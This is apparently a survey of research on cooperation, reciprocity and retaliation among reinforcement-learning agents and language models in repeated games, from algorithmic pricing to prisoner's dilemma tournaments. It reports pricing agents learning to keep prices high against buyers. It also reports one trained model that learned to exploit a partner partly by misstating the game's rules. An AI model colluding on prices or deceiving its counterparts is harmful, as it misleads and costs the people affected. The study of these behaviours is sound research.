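To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and both then returned gradually to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that undercut lost more in the price war than it had gained. Grim trigger never appeared. The researchers explain that exploration would sooner or later have set it off and trapped both agents in a long punishment.

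The opening moves had little effect on these results, since the agents began with random prices and typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Memory and the weight agents gave to future profits mattered far more. Agents with no memory, which could not respond to a price cut, made only modest gains. When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%.

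### Whether the price war is really retaliation

A price war after a price cut looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market and found the same pattern. Prices were about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They then turned off learning and ran other tests on the agents.

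| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one agent to undercut for one round | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Force one agent to raise its price | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Compute the best possible plan against the partner's fixed rule | 17.5% more profit on average |
| Pair agents from different training runs | Price gain above the competitive level fell by 80% |
| Pair each agent with a grim trigger program that starts at a high price | 77% of agents undercut it within four rounds |

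The reaction to a price rise is compatible with punishment, because a rule could punish any departure from the agreed price. The best-plan test is stronger evidence against it. Effective punishment should make every deviation unprofitable, but the agents' responses deterred only the simplest kind. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by changing its behaviour. However, finding the best plan requires complete knowledge of the partner's table, which a real competitor would rarely have.

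Calvano and colleagues supported their own reading with evidence that, after a small price cut, both agents cut further before recovering, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. They also found that prices returned to their usual level from every possible starting point in 92% of sessions, which they took as a sign of robust cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much the same in 89% of pairs, but concluded that if prices recover from any disturbance, their recovery after a price cut is no evidence that the agents have a rule for dealing with price cuts.

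The test with new partners is the most relevant to how an agent should respond to others. Tit for tat uses the same rule in every match, whereas these agents had learned to cooperate only with the partner they trained with. Calvano and colleagues had also switched partners, but they let the agents keep learning. Profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

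The role of optimistic starting values is also in dispute. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to other economists, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that random exploration leads to genuinely collusive strategies. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the same group treats high prices as spurious when they result from optimistic starting values. That label fits agents that keep prices high only because they have never learned what undercutting would earn. It fits Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem less well, because although optimism explains how the agents there come to cooperate, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium once they have learned it.

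### Evidence beyond the simulated market

The most obvious obstacle to applying these results to real markets is that Q-learning is slow. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experimental study, treats it as too slow to learn while a business is running. But a firm could train an agent in advance or write a similar rule by hand. Neural networks may also shorten the process, since in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) they learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs. It is still unclear whether such trial and error resembles what pricing software does in real markets.

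Most simulations also measure prices only after exploration has faded. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) considers agents that keep exploring and so keep disturbing each other. How long they keep prices high depends on how well their cooperation survives these disturbances. Strategies that look collusive once learning has stopped may therefore do much less harm while learning continues.

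Learning does not always raise prices, either. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers' agents choose advertising bids as well as prices, and under some market conditions the learned prices fall below the competitive level. So whether buyers lose when sellers' agents learn together depends partly on what the agents control besides price.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing spread after 2017. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study by Stephanie Assad and others, which found that profit margins rose only where several competing stations had adopted the software. One would expect this if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. However, firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so researchers cannot tell from the margins alone whether the algorithms punished price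 cuts or merely stopped trying them.

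## Deep reinforcement learning agents built or trained to reciprocate

The prisoner's dilemma has a move called cooperation, and in a pricing game a price cut is easy to recognise. In a video game, an agent moves up, down, left or right, and none of these moves is cooperative in itself. The agent needs a way to work out what cooperating means before it can open with cooperation.

Deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts a neural network by trial and error to earn more reward, can train agents to play such games. Some researchers have used it to train a cooperative way of playing, then programmed the agent to start that way. Others give the agent no default and design it to take its partner's learning into account.

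### Tit for tat without labelled moves

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a reciprocating agent for two games. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins in each player's colour appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the Atari game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the pair does best by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring.

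Their method has five steps.

1. Before the game, two policies (rules for choosing moves) develop through self-play. Agents learning the cooperative policy receive the sum of both players' points as their reward, while agents learning the selfish policy receive only their own points.
2. The finished agent begins the game with the cooperative policy.
3. It compares each of its partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made. If they differ, it simulates many continuations from each move, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average points is the partner's estimated gain from deviating.
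4. It adds these gains to a running account and keeps cooperating while the total stays below a threshold.
5. Once the total crosses the threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, by a chosen factor. It then clears the account and cooperates again.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once gains 2 points. It then loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. If the factor is 1.5, the punishment must take away more than 1.5 times the gain, or 3 points, so it lasts two rounds. A permanent defector would earn 5, 1, 1 repeatedly, an average of 2.33. It would average the same against generous tit for tat that overlooks a third of defections.

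Unlike tit for tat, this agent returns to cooperation on schedule, whatever its partner does during the punishment. It also judges moves by their consequences. If a partner takes a different route but leaves the agent's coins alone, the agent estimates the partner's gain at about zero and keeps cooperating.

The table shows the average points each strategy earned in Coins.

| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a selfish player | Against the reciprocating agent |
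|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish policy | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Reciprocating agent | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim trigger | 109 | 2 | 33 |

Against a selfish partner, the reciprocating agent earned 16 points less than the selfish policy did, but against a copy of itself it earned 31 points more than the selfish policy would have. If all partners were of these two kinds, reciprocating would earn more on average when more than about a third of them reciprocated. The cooperative opening accounts for only part of the 16-point loss, because the agent also risks being exploited each time it returns to cooperation.

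Grim trigger also began with the cooperative policy, but two copies of it averaged only 2 points each, no better than two selfish players, because each treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as defection, even a harmless one. Comparing it with the reciprocating agent doesn't isolate the effect of forgiveness, because the reciprocating agent also had a better test for defection.

In Pong, two reciprocating agents averaged −2 points each, compared with −1 for two cooperators and −7 for two selfish players. Against a selfish player, a reciprocating agent scored 1 point less than a selfish one would, according to the paper's summary, but the full results imply a difference of 4 points.

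Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners in Coins. The learners took every coin they could when the partner always cooperated or always played selfishly. They learned to cooperate with the reciprocating agent, and this raised both players' scores.

### Judging a partner only by results

The running account requires the agent to see its partner's moves and run many simulations. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, tried a simpler rule that looks only at the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold T and plays selfishly otherwise:

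T = (1 − α) × reward when both cooperate + α × reward when only the agent cooperates

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and α = 0.1, T is 2.7. If a partner has cooperated in every other round, one unanswered defection in the first ten rounds triggers punishment, but a later one does not. Because early results can be misleading, the researchers used simulated games to set a separate threshold for each point in the game. A partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra points, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize."

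The rule was tested in Fishery, a game in which two players on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but those that swim across to the other player mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish alone. The agent following the rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped selfish players from fully exploiting it.

The rule failed in a riskier version of Pong. When a player scored, its opponent had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points instead of always losing 2. The average loss was the same, but a selfish player could score several times before the agent lost any points. The next table compares the two ways of judging a partner in matches of fixed length.

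| Measure | Ordinary Pong, own rewards | Ordinary Pong, partner's gains | Risky Pong, own rewards | Risky Pong, partner's gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points against a copy | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Points against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's benefit from cooperating instead of playing selfishly | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, the agent that watched only its own rewards lost heavily to selfish players and gave its partners a reason to be selfish. Estimating the partner's gain avoided both problems, because a goal had the same expected consequences whether or not points were lost. However, agents that used this method did worse when paired with copies of themselves.

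### Learning to reciprocate without a default

Ordinary learners seldom discover reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents with a one-round memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, starting each match as if both players had just cooperated. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperation was the better move even in a single round.

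Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the learning rule instead. An ordinary, or "naive", learner improves its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. Their agent, LOLA, assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step of its own. Writing θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policies and V₁ for the first player's expected payoff, the two learners try to increase different quantities:

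- naive learner: V₁(θ₁, θ₂)
- LOLA: V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's expected learning step

The partner learns from what the first player does, so its learning step depends on the first player's parameters, θ₁. If a LOLA agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, its partner's next learning step is more likely to move towards cooperation. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

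In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents had a one-round memory and learned both their opening move and their responses. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 a round, and mutual defection gave each −2. The researchers trained each pair 50 times, using either exact calculations of the expected payoffs or estimates from sampled games.

| Pair of learners | Tit for tat play | Average points per round |
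|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

With exact calculations, most LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the first round without being programmed to. Naive learners ended up defecting almost all the time, so their 20% share of tit for tat play brought them little cooperation. This comparison measures the value of the whole learned policy and doesn't isolate the effect of the opening move.

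A LOLA agent also did better than a naive partner, averaging −1.28 to the partner's −1.54. Both scores were higher than the −1.99 that two naive learners earned in the same experiment. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. The share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's policy from the partner's moves.

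LOLA's main weakness is that it assumes its partner is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a more consistent version, calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting itself. LOLA is also too slow for large networks because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

### Advantage alignment and language models

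*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces LOLA's prediction of the partner's learning step with a simpler calculation. An advantage measures how much better a move turns out than the agent would expect on average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely when its advantage is positive. For the move in round t, advantage alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × (discounted sum of the agent's advantages before round t)

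Here A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and its partner's advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. Training favours moves that help the partner if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner if they have gone badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting policy closely resembled tit for tat.

The extra term is zero in the opening round because there are no earlier advantages to add up, so the method doesn't directly reward a cooperative opening. The agent can still learn to open cooperatively if that leads to better results over the rest of the match.

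In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied advantage alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families more selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially earned higher rewards than constant defection would earn, but then drifted towards constant defection.

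A model trained with advantage alignment learned to cooperate in the first round and then respond to its partner's moves. It cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators. Against a permanent defector, it lost the first round by cooperating, then defected. In a test of the method's components, copies playing each other averaged 2.96 points a round with the extra term and 1.0 without it.

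The researchers also used a game in which players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. A cooperative player leaves more of an item to the player who values it more, while a greedy player always claims everything.

| Trained model's partner | Model's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Always greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |

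Two greedy players earned 82.5 each, so the model lost almost nothing by being willing to cooperate. An unconditional cooperator earned only 68.3 against a greedy partner. But the model took more than an equal share from partners that never retaliated, so it was not purely reciprocal.

Piche and colleagues then ran a test like Lerer and Peysakhovich's, in which new learners trained against fixed partners. In a game that combined dividing coins with conversation, a learner facing GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, learned to exploit it, partly by misstating the rules. A learner facing the advantage-alignment model learned to cooperate instead.

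These results depend heavily on the training. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, failed. Training also requires the partner's advantages, though the finished model plays without them. The team behind these results included developers of the original method. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left advantage alignment out of their comparison in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because it failed their reproduction checks.

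### Cooperation from varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues obtained cooperation without a special shaping term. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and remembered every round. Half of each agent's training matches were against another learner and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Each agent had to work out from its partner's moves what kind of partner it faced.

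Under these conditions, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection if the researchers identified each partner at the start or removed the fixed strategies from training.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, in which one agent takes the larger share of the gains from cooperation. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt during a match, which leaves it open to extortion. To test this, the researchers stopped training one such agent and trained a second against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When they then trained two extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. These agents adapted to each other's pressure, whereas fixed extortioners would have ended up defecting together. With one of the two learning algorithms, however, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

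Partway through the mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a match and cooperated more later in the match. These matches were recorded during training, so the finished agents may open differently.

### A learned rule with no cooperative opening

Lee and colleagues used training to discover a learning rule they call DUOS. An agent using it starts with a random policy, plays 50 matches of 20 rounds against the same partner, and revises its policy after every match. The revisions can change the opening move, so the agent can open later matches differently depending on how the partner behaved in earlier ones.

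Against copies of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end. Against a naive learner, both players at first cooperated about half the time, but by the end the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed each series of matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so it was the changes in DUOS's policy that had led the naive learner to cooperate.

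DUOS earned the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament despite losing six of its eight pairings. It cooperated with copies of itself partly because of its training objective. In self-play, which made up 40% of the initial training mixture, each copy received the average of both players' payoffs, so cooperation did not have to emerge from self-interest alone.

The same approach had little effect in Coin Game, a version of Coins. There the discovered rule behaved almost exactly like ordinary reinforcement learning, and DUOS finished third of five.

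## Language models playing against classic strategies

A language model can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma without being trained specifically for it. The experimenter describes the payoffs in a prompt (the text the model receives), asks for a move, adds the result to the prompt and asks again. The model's opening move and later responses depend on the wording of the prompt and on its general training, which includes a great deal of writing about tit for tat.

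### Two early findings

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play games that it knew would last ten rounds. The prompt called the two moves F and J so that their names would not suggest an answer. When one partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which is also how grim trigger would respond. The result stayed the same when the researchers reordered the options, relabelled them, or counted the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

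GPT-4's continued defection raised its own score because this partner never retaliated. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player that cooperates in round one and then always defects would earn 45 points against this partner, and the partner would earn 5. If the player used tit for tat instead, each would earn 29.

Akata and colleagues then added to the prompt that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, and GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three, as tit for tat would have. The payoffs and the other player's moves were the same as before, so this one remark was enough to change how GPT-4 responded.

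*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) also found that in five-round games, GPT-4 rarely returned to cooperation after mutual defection. The prompts gave each player a character. Two "fair" players cooperated nearly all the time, two "selfish" players less than 10% of the time, and a mixed pair less than 20%.

Other models were more forgiving. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds, after checking that the models could answer questions about the game's rules and history. All three tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also forgave many defections when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 exploited its partners unless they always cooperated.

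The partners in these games cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Nothing the models did could influence them, so defecting in every round would have earned the most. The results show how inclined the models were to cooperate, but not whether opening with cooperation earns more. The models could also easily avoid defecting first against hostile partners, since a partner that defects half the time has a 75% chance of defecting at least once in the first two rounds.

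### A population of programs and language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into populations with ten classic strategies. Each population started with 24 agents, two for each strategy, two for an OpenAI model and two for a Google Gemini model. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other, for a total of 276 matches. Strategies that scored well then gained copies at the expense of those that scored badly.

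The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The models received a prompt with the payoffs, the chance of ending, the history of the current match and an instruction to maximise their total score. They had to explain their reasoning before each move.

Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, one at 10% and one at 25%. The others used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of these returned a randomly playing agent to the population in each phase. Another, with 20 agents, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the classic strategies, Random and Bayesian. Bayesian guesses which of four simple strategies its partner is using and plays the best reply.

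The ten classic strategies were favorable opponents for an agent that opened with cooperation. Seven always cooperated in round one, only suspicious tit for tat always opened with defection, and the always-defect strategy was not included.

The table gives the percentage of moves in which each model cooperated, both overall and immediately after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report the second figure for the older models.

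| Tournament | Gemini, all moves | OpenAI, all moves | Gemini, after being exploited | OpenAI, after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1 | 80.9 | – | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3 | 80.2 | – | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 | 1.7 | 18.5 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Newer models, 10%, Random put back | 84.4 | 87.3 | 11.0 | 23.4 |
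| Three companies' models, 10% | 92.5 | 95.7 | 9.1 | 47.3 |

### When cooperation was worth it

The three chances of ending correspond to continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two are above the thresholds for cooperating with grim trigger (0.5) and with tit for tat (about 0.67), and the third is below both.

Against tit for tat, when each round has a 25% chance of being the last, an agent that always cooperates can expect 12 points, compared with 11.4 for one that defects first and then copies its partner's previous move. When that chance is 75%, the cooperator can expect only 4 points, while the agent that defects first can expect 5.3.

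Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the OpenAI model should have cooperated less as matches grew shorter. The thresholds support this argument only in the 75% setting. In the 25% setting, a player that meets mostly reciprocators still does best by cooperating with them, so OpenAI's steady 87% cooperation rate was not a mistake in itself. Gemini did not need to reduce its cooperation from 85% to 77% either, although defecting scored higher against partners such as Random in every setting.

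At 75%, Gemini almost always defected, as the thresholds imply it should. OpenAI's model instead cooperated more than it had in longer matches and, according to Payne and Alloui-Cros, never defected first.

The paper does not tabulate opening moves, but Gemini's can be inferred in the 75% setting. Gemini never cooperated after any of the four possible results of a previous round, so its few cooperative moves must all have been opening moves. Since about three quarters of all moves in this setting are opening moves, Gemini opened with cooperation in roughly 3% of its matches. In the longer matches, openings cannot be separated from responses in the overall cooperation rates.

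### After a partner's defection

Gemini rarely cooperated immediately after a partner exploited it. OpenAI's model did so about one time in six at the three standard settings, though the figure at 75% is based on only about six cases. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after being exploited, more than any other model.

In the three-company tournament, Claude and OpenAI's model both forgave far more than the roughly one-quarter of defections that a player can safely forgive when the continuation probability is 0.9. This leniency did little harm to their results because all the other agents except Random nearly always continued mutual cooperation once it had begun. They might have done much worse against a program designed to test for such leniency.

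Both models were less like tit for tat than their high cooperation rates suggest. After a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated, tit for tat always cooperates. In the 10% condition, OpenAI's model did so 33% of the time and Gemini 20%. After mutual defection, each cooperated in fewer than 10% of cases. Grim trigger would never cooperate in either situation, so both models were closer to it than to tit for tat. But these rates depend on the partners. A model may often have been exploiting Random, against which continued defection is the best reply, and it might have returned to cooperation with a partner that reciprocated.

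When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept putting Random back, Gemini's rate of cooperating after being exploited rose from 3.4% to 11.0%. They interpret this as learning to forgive in a noisy environment. However, the models had no memory of earlier matches and could not have learned from the prompt, as described, that Random kept returning. The difference more likely came from chance or from the partners Gemini met. Forgiving Random is not useful anyway, since cooperating with it earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3.

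### Who survived

The researchers divided each agent's average score per move by the average for all strategies, squared the result, multiplied it by the agent's number of copies, and rounded to a whole number. A strategy with two copies kept two if it scored between about 87% and 112% of the average. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, the population did not change in any of the five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this a stable equilibrium, but the rounding could hide consistent differences in score. Gemini ranked fourth by score in that tournament, and OpenAI's model ranked eighth.

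At 10%, OpenAI's newer model grew from two copies to three, while Gemini kept two. Bayesian did best, ending with seven. Among the older models, both companies' agents kept two copies, while win-stay, lose-shift grew the most, ending with six, followed by grim trigger with five. In the three-company tournament, where each kind of agent began with four copies, Gemini and Bayesian finished with six, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three.

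Tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat both played in six of the seven tournaments, each starting with two copies. Their results in the same population are the most direct evidence here about opening moves.

| Tournament | Tit for tat, final copies | Suspicious tit for tat, final copies |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 2 | 0 |
| Older models, 25% | 3 | 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Newer models, 10%, Random put back | 2 | 0 |
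| Newer models, 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 0 | 8 |

The cooperative opening did better in all three tournaments where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. At 25%, it had a slight advantage in one tournament and none in the other, as expected when the two openings' scores against tit for tat differ by about half a point. At 75%, the defecting opening won easily. Three matches in four ended after a single round, so tit for tat usually had no chance to retaliate or to benefit from cooperation.

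By the fourth phase at 75%, only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat remained. Both nearly always opened with defection and neither would then be the first to cooperate, so almost every match was mutual defection. Each pair earned about 2 points a round, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Opening with defection was the best choice for each agent, but selection for it left the whole population with low scores.

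This also helps explain why Gemini and OpenAI's model had similar averages over the whole tournament, 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, even though Gemini took over most of the population and OpenAI's model disappeared. OpenAI's agents were gone by the third phase, so their average comes from the early phases, when there were still cooperators to play. Gemini's average includes the later phases, when hardly any agents cooperated.

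The tournaments do not settle how harshly to retaliate. With the older models at 10%, grim trigger beat tit for tat by five copies to two. With the newer models at 10%, the two tied, and when Random kept returning, generous tit for tat beat both, with four copies to their two each. Permanent retaliation may have done well here, as in Slany and Kienreich's tournaments, because it exploits Random.

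Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their four core tournaments only once. The nearly 32,000 moves are weaker evidence than they seem, because a few lucky matches in the first phase can change which partners everyone meets later. An average difference of one or two copies between strategies could easily be chance. The collapse of cooperation at 75% is less likely to be luck, since the payoffs predict it. All five language models now have successors, so their individual styles are of little use for judging current systems.

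### 240 classic strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They repeated every pairing 20 times with the standard payoffs.

They measured three traits separately. Initial cooperation is cooperating in the first round. After an opponent defects, cooperating in the next round is forgiveness and defecting is retaliation.

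Singh and colleagues conclude that language models are nice and generous, retaliate when provoked, and do at least as well as the best classic strategies. The main text does not name the models or give a figure for any of the three traits, so readers cannot tell how much the opening move contributed. The paper also measures success partly by matches won, a measure on which tit for tat always does badly.

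The paper's comparison with people is even harder to use because its reported results are inconsistent. Ten participants and the best-performing model each played a partner that changed strategy during the match. The introduction describes the model as slower to adapt than people, but the table shows it adapting in 3.7 rounds, compared with 5.4 for people. The table also shows the model averaging 4.25 points against fixed strategies while cooperating in 81.4% of moves. If those figures cover the same rounds, its average could not have exceeded 3.37, even if every partner had always cooperated.

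Singh and colleagues tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one that produced the most consistent behaviour. This is a sensible way to avoid an obviously biased prompt, but it doesn't show how differently the models would have played with another prompt.

### How much the prompt changes

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model play a ten-round game with the standard payoffs against either a copy of itself or one of four fixed programs: tit for tat, always cooperate, always defect and Random. They changed one feature of the prompt at a time and ran each version 30 times.

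The first feature was the format of the persona, the description of the character the model should play. Every version described a strategic player that wanted to maximise its payoff, but one was a prose paragraph, another a bulleted list and the third a table. The second feature was the framing of the game, which used neutral language, moral language or the language of risk. The third was how the prompt presented the history of earlier rounds.

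*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a fuller study by the same group, reports the largest change in cooperation that each feature produced when a model played a copy of itself. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

| Feature changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
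| Persona format | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Framing of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

With the persona written in prose, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves. With the persona written as a bulleted list, they cooperated in 23.0% of moves, and each earned 1.48 fewer points per round. Whether the model appeared to be mostly cooperative therefore depended on the layout of its instructions.

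The format also mattered against fixed programs. When the partner always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points a round with the table than with prose. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the 2.00 gap means that the model always cooperated when given prose and always defected when given the table. With the bulleted list, it cooperated about 73% of the time.

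Switching from prose to the bulleted list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points when averaged over the four fixed programs, compared with 75.2 points when it played a copy of itself. One likely reason is that a copy can respond to a defection by defecting, while three of the four programs don't react to the model's moves. Format also affected Claude and Gemini more when they played copies of themselves, but it affected DeepSeek less.

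These rates cover all ten rounds, so they do not show whether the format changed the opening move, later responses, or both. Some defections may also be artificial, because the software recorded a defection whenever it failed twice to read a valid move in the model's answer.

The largest effects do not carry over directly to the earlier studies, because Akata and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues, and Payne and Alloui-Cros did not give their players a character. But they all had to describe the game and its history, and changes in framing alone moved GPT-5.2 by 19 points. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with newer models, different wording might have closed or reversed the gaps between Gemini and OpenAI's model of 2 points at 10% and 10 points at 25%. The gap at 75% was more than 90 points, which is larger than any effect in the audit.

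Ye and colleagues conclude that a claim of stable cooperation is "implementation-sensitive" if changing the layout of a persona can overturn it. They acknowledge that other researchers had checked some of their prompts, but note that Akata's and Fontana's teams had not varied persona, framing and history together.

Personas do not affect every model so strongly. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 personas to four small models, which each played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. The game had the standard payoffs, but the players talked before choosing. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. The two Gemma models varied more, but phi4 and Ministral 3 cooperated throughout most of their matches, which left their personas less room to change the outcome.

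### Reciting tit for tat

A language model that opens with cooperation may just be repeating advice from its training data. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), both GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo mentioned tit for tat in their reasoning and described it as starting with cooperation. If models are repeating such advice, their success against classic strategies mostly reflects how well the advice suits a familiar game.

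Payne and Alloui-Cros accept that their models had learned the literature, but give three reasons to think the models did more than recall it. The models faced situations that no earlier tournament contained, including other language models, partners that played partly at random and matches of uncertain length. Gemini and OpenAI's model played differently from each other, although both had presumably been trained on the same literature. In their written explanations, the models often identified a pattern in the partner's moves before choosing a response.

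The first reply is weaker than it looks because tit for tat needs only the partner's last move, so a model can apply a memorised version to a partner it has never met. The differences in style show that the models were not all following the same memorised rule, but those differences could come from training as well as from reasoning. The third reply depends on whether the explanations produced the moves.

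One of Gemini's explanations, from the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, offers some evidence that they did. Gemini miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33, and opened with cooperation. This was the only cooperative move among the 146 sampled cases in that tournament where Gemini's explanation mentioned the likely end of the match. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini would probably have defected without the error. But the explanation also named tit for tat and listed its virtues in terms close to Axelrod's. Gemini seems to have used the calculation to decide whether the familiar advice applied.

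A better test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar advice no longer fits. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* compared how often models defected in the first round under the standard payoffs and under a flipped payoff matrix.

| Model | Standard payoffs | Flipped payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0% | 70% |
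| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 10% | 15% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answering directly | 0% | 0% |

Mistral-Nemo's opening hardly changed, while GPT-4o's changed considerably, though less when it wrote out its reasoning first. In that reasoning, it identified the game as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the prompt had not named, but got some of the new payoffs wrong, still describing the defector as going free and the cooperator as receiving the longest sentence, as in the usual story. For these two models, at least, a cooperative opening in the standard game is weak evidence that they would open well in a game that only resembles it.

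## Language models with fixed and with changing partners

In the matches described so far, players kept the same partner throughout, so a player who opened with cooperation could benefit if that partner cooperated in return. An agent that buys services from many other agents may meet each of them only once. Cooperating first then benefits the agent only if later partners find out about it and respond. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same language models in both situations.

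### Six players and four games

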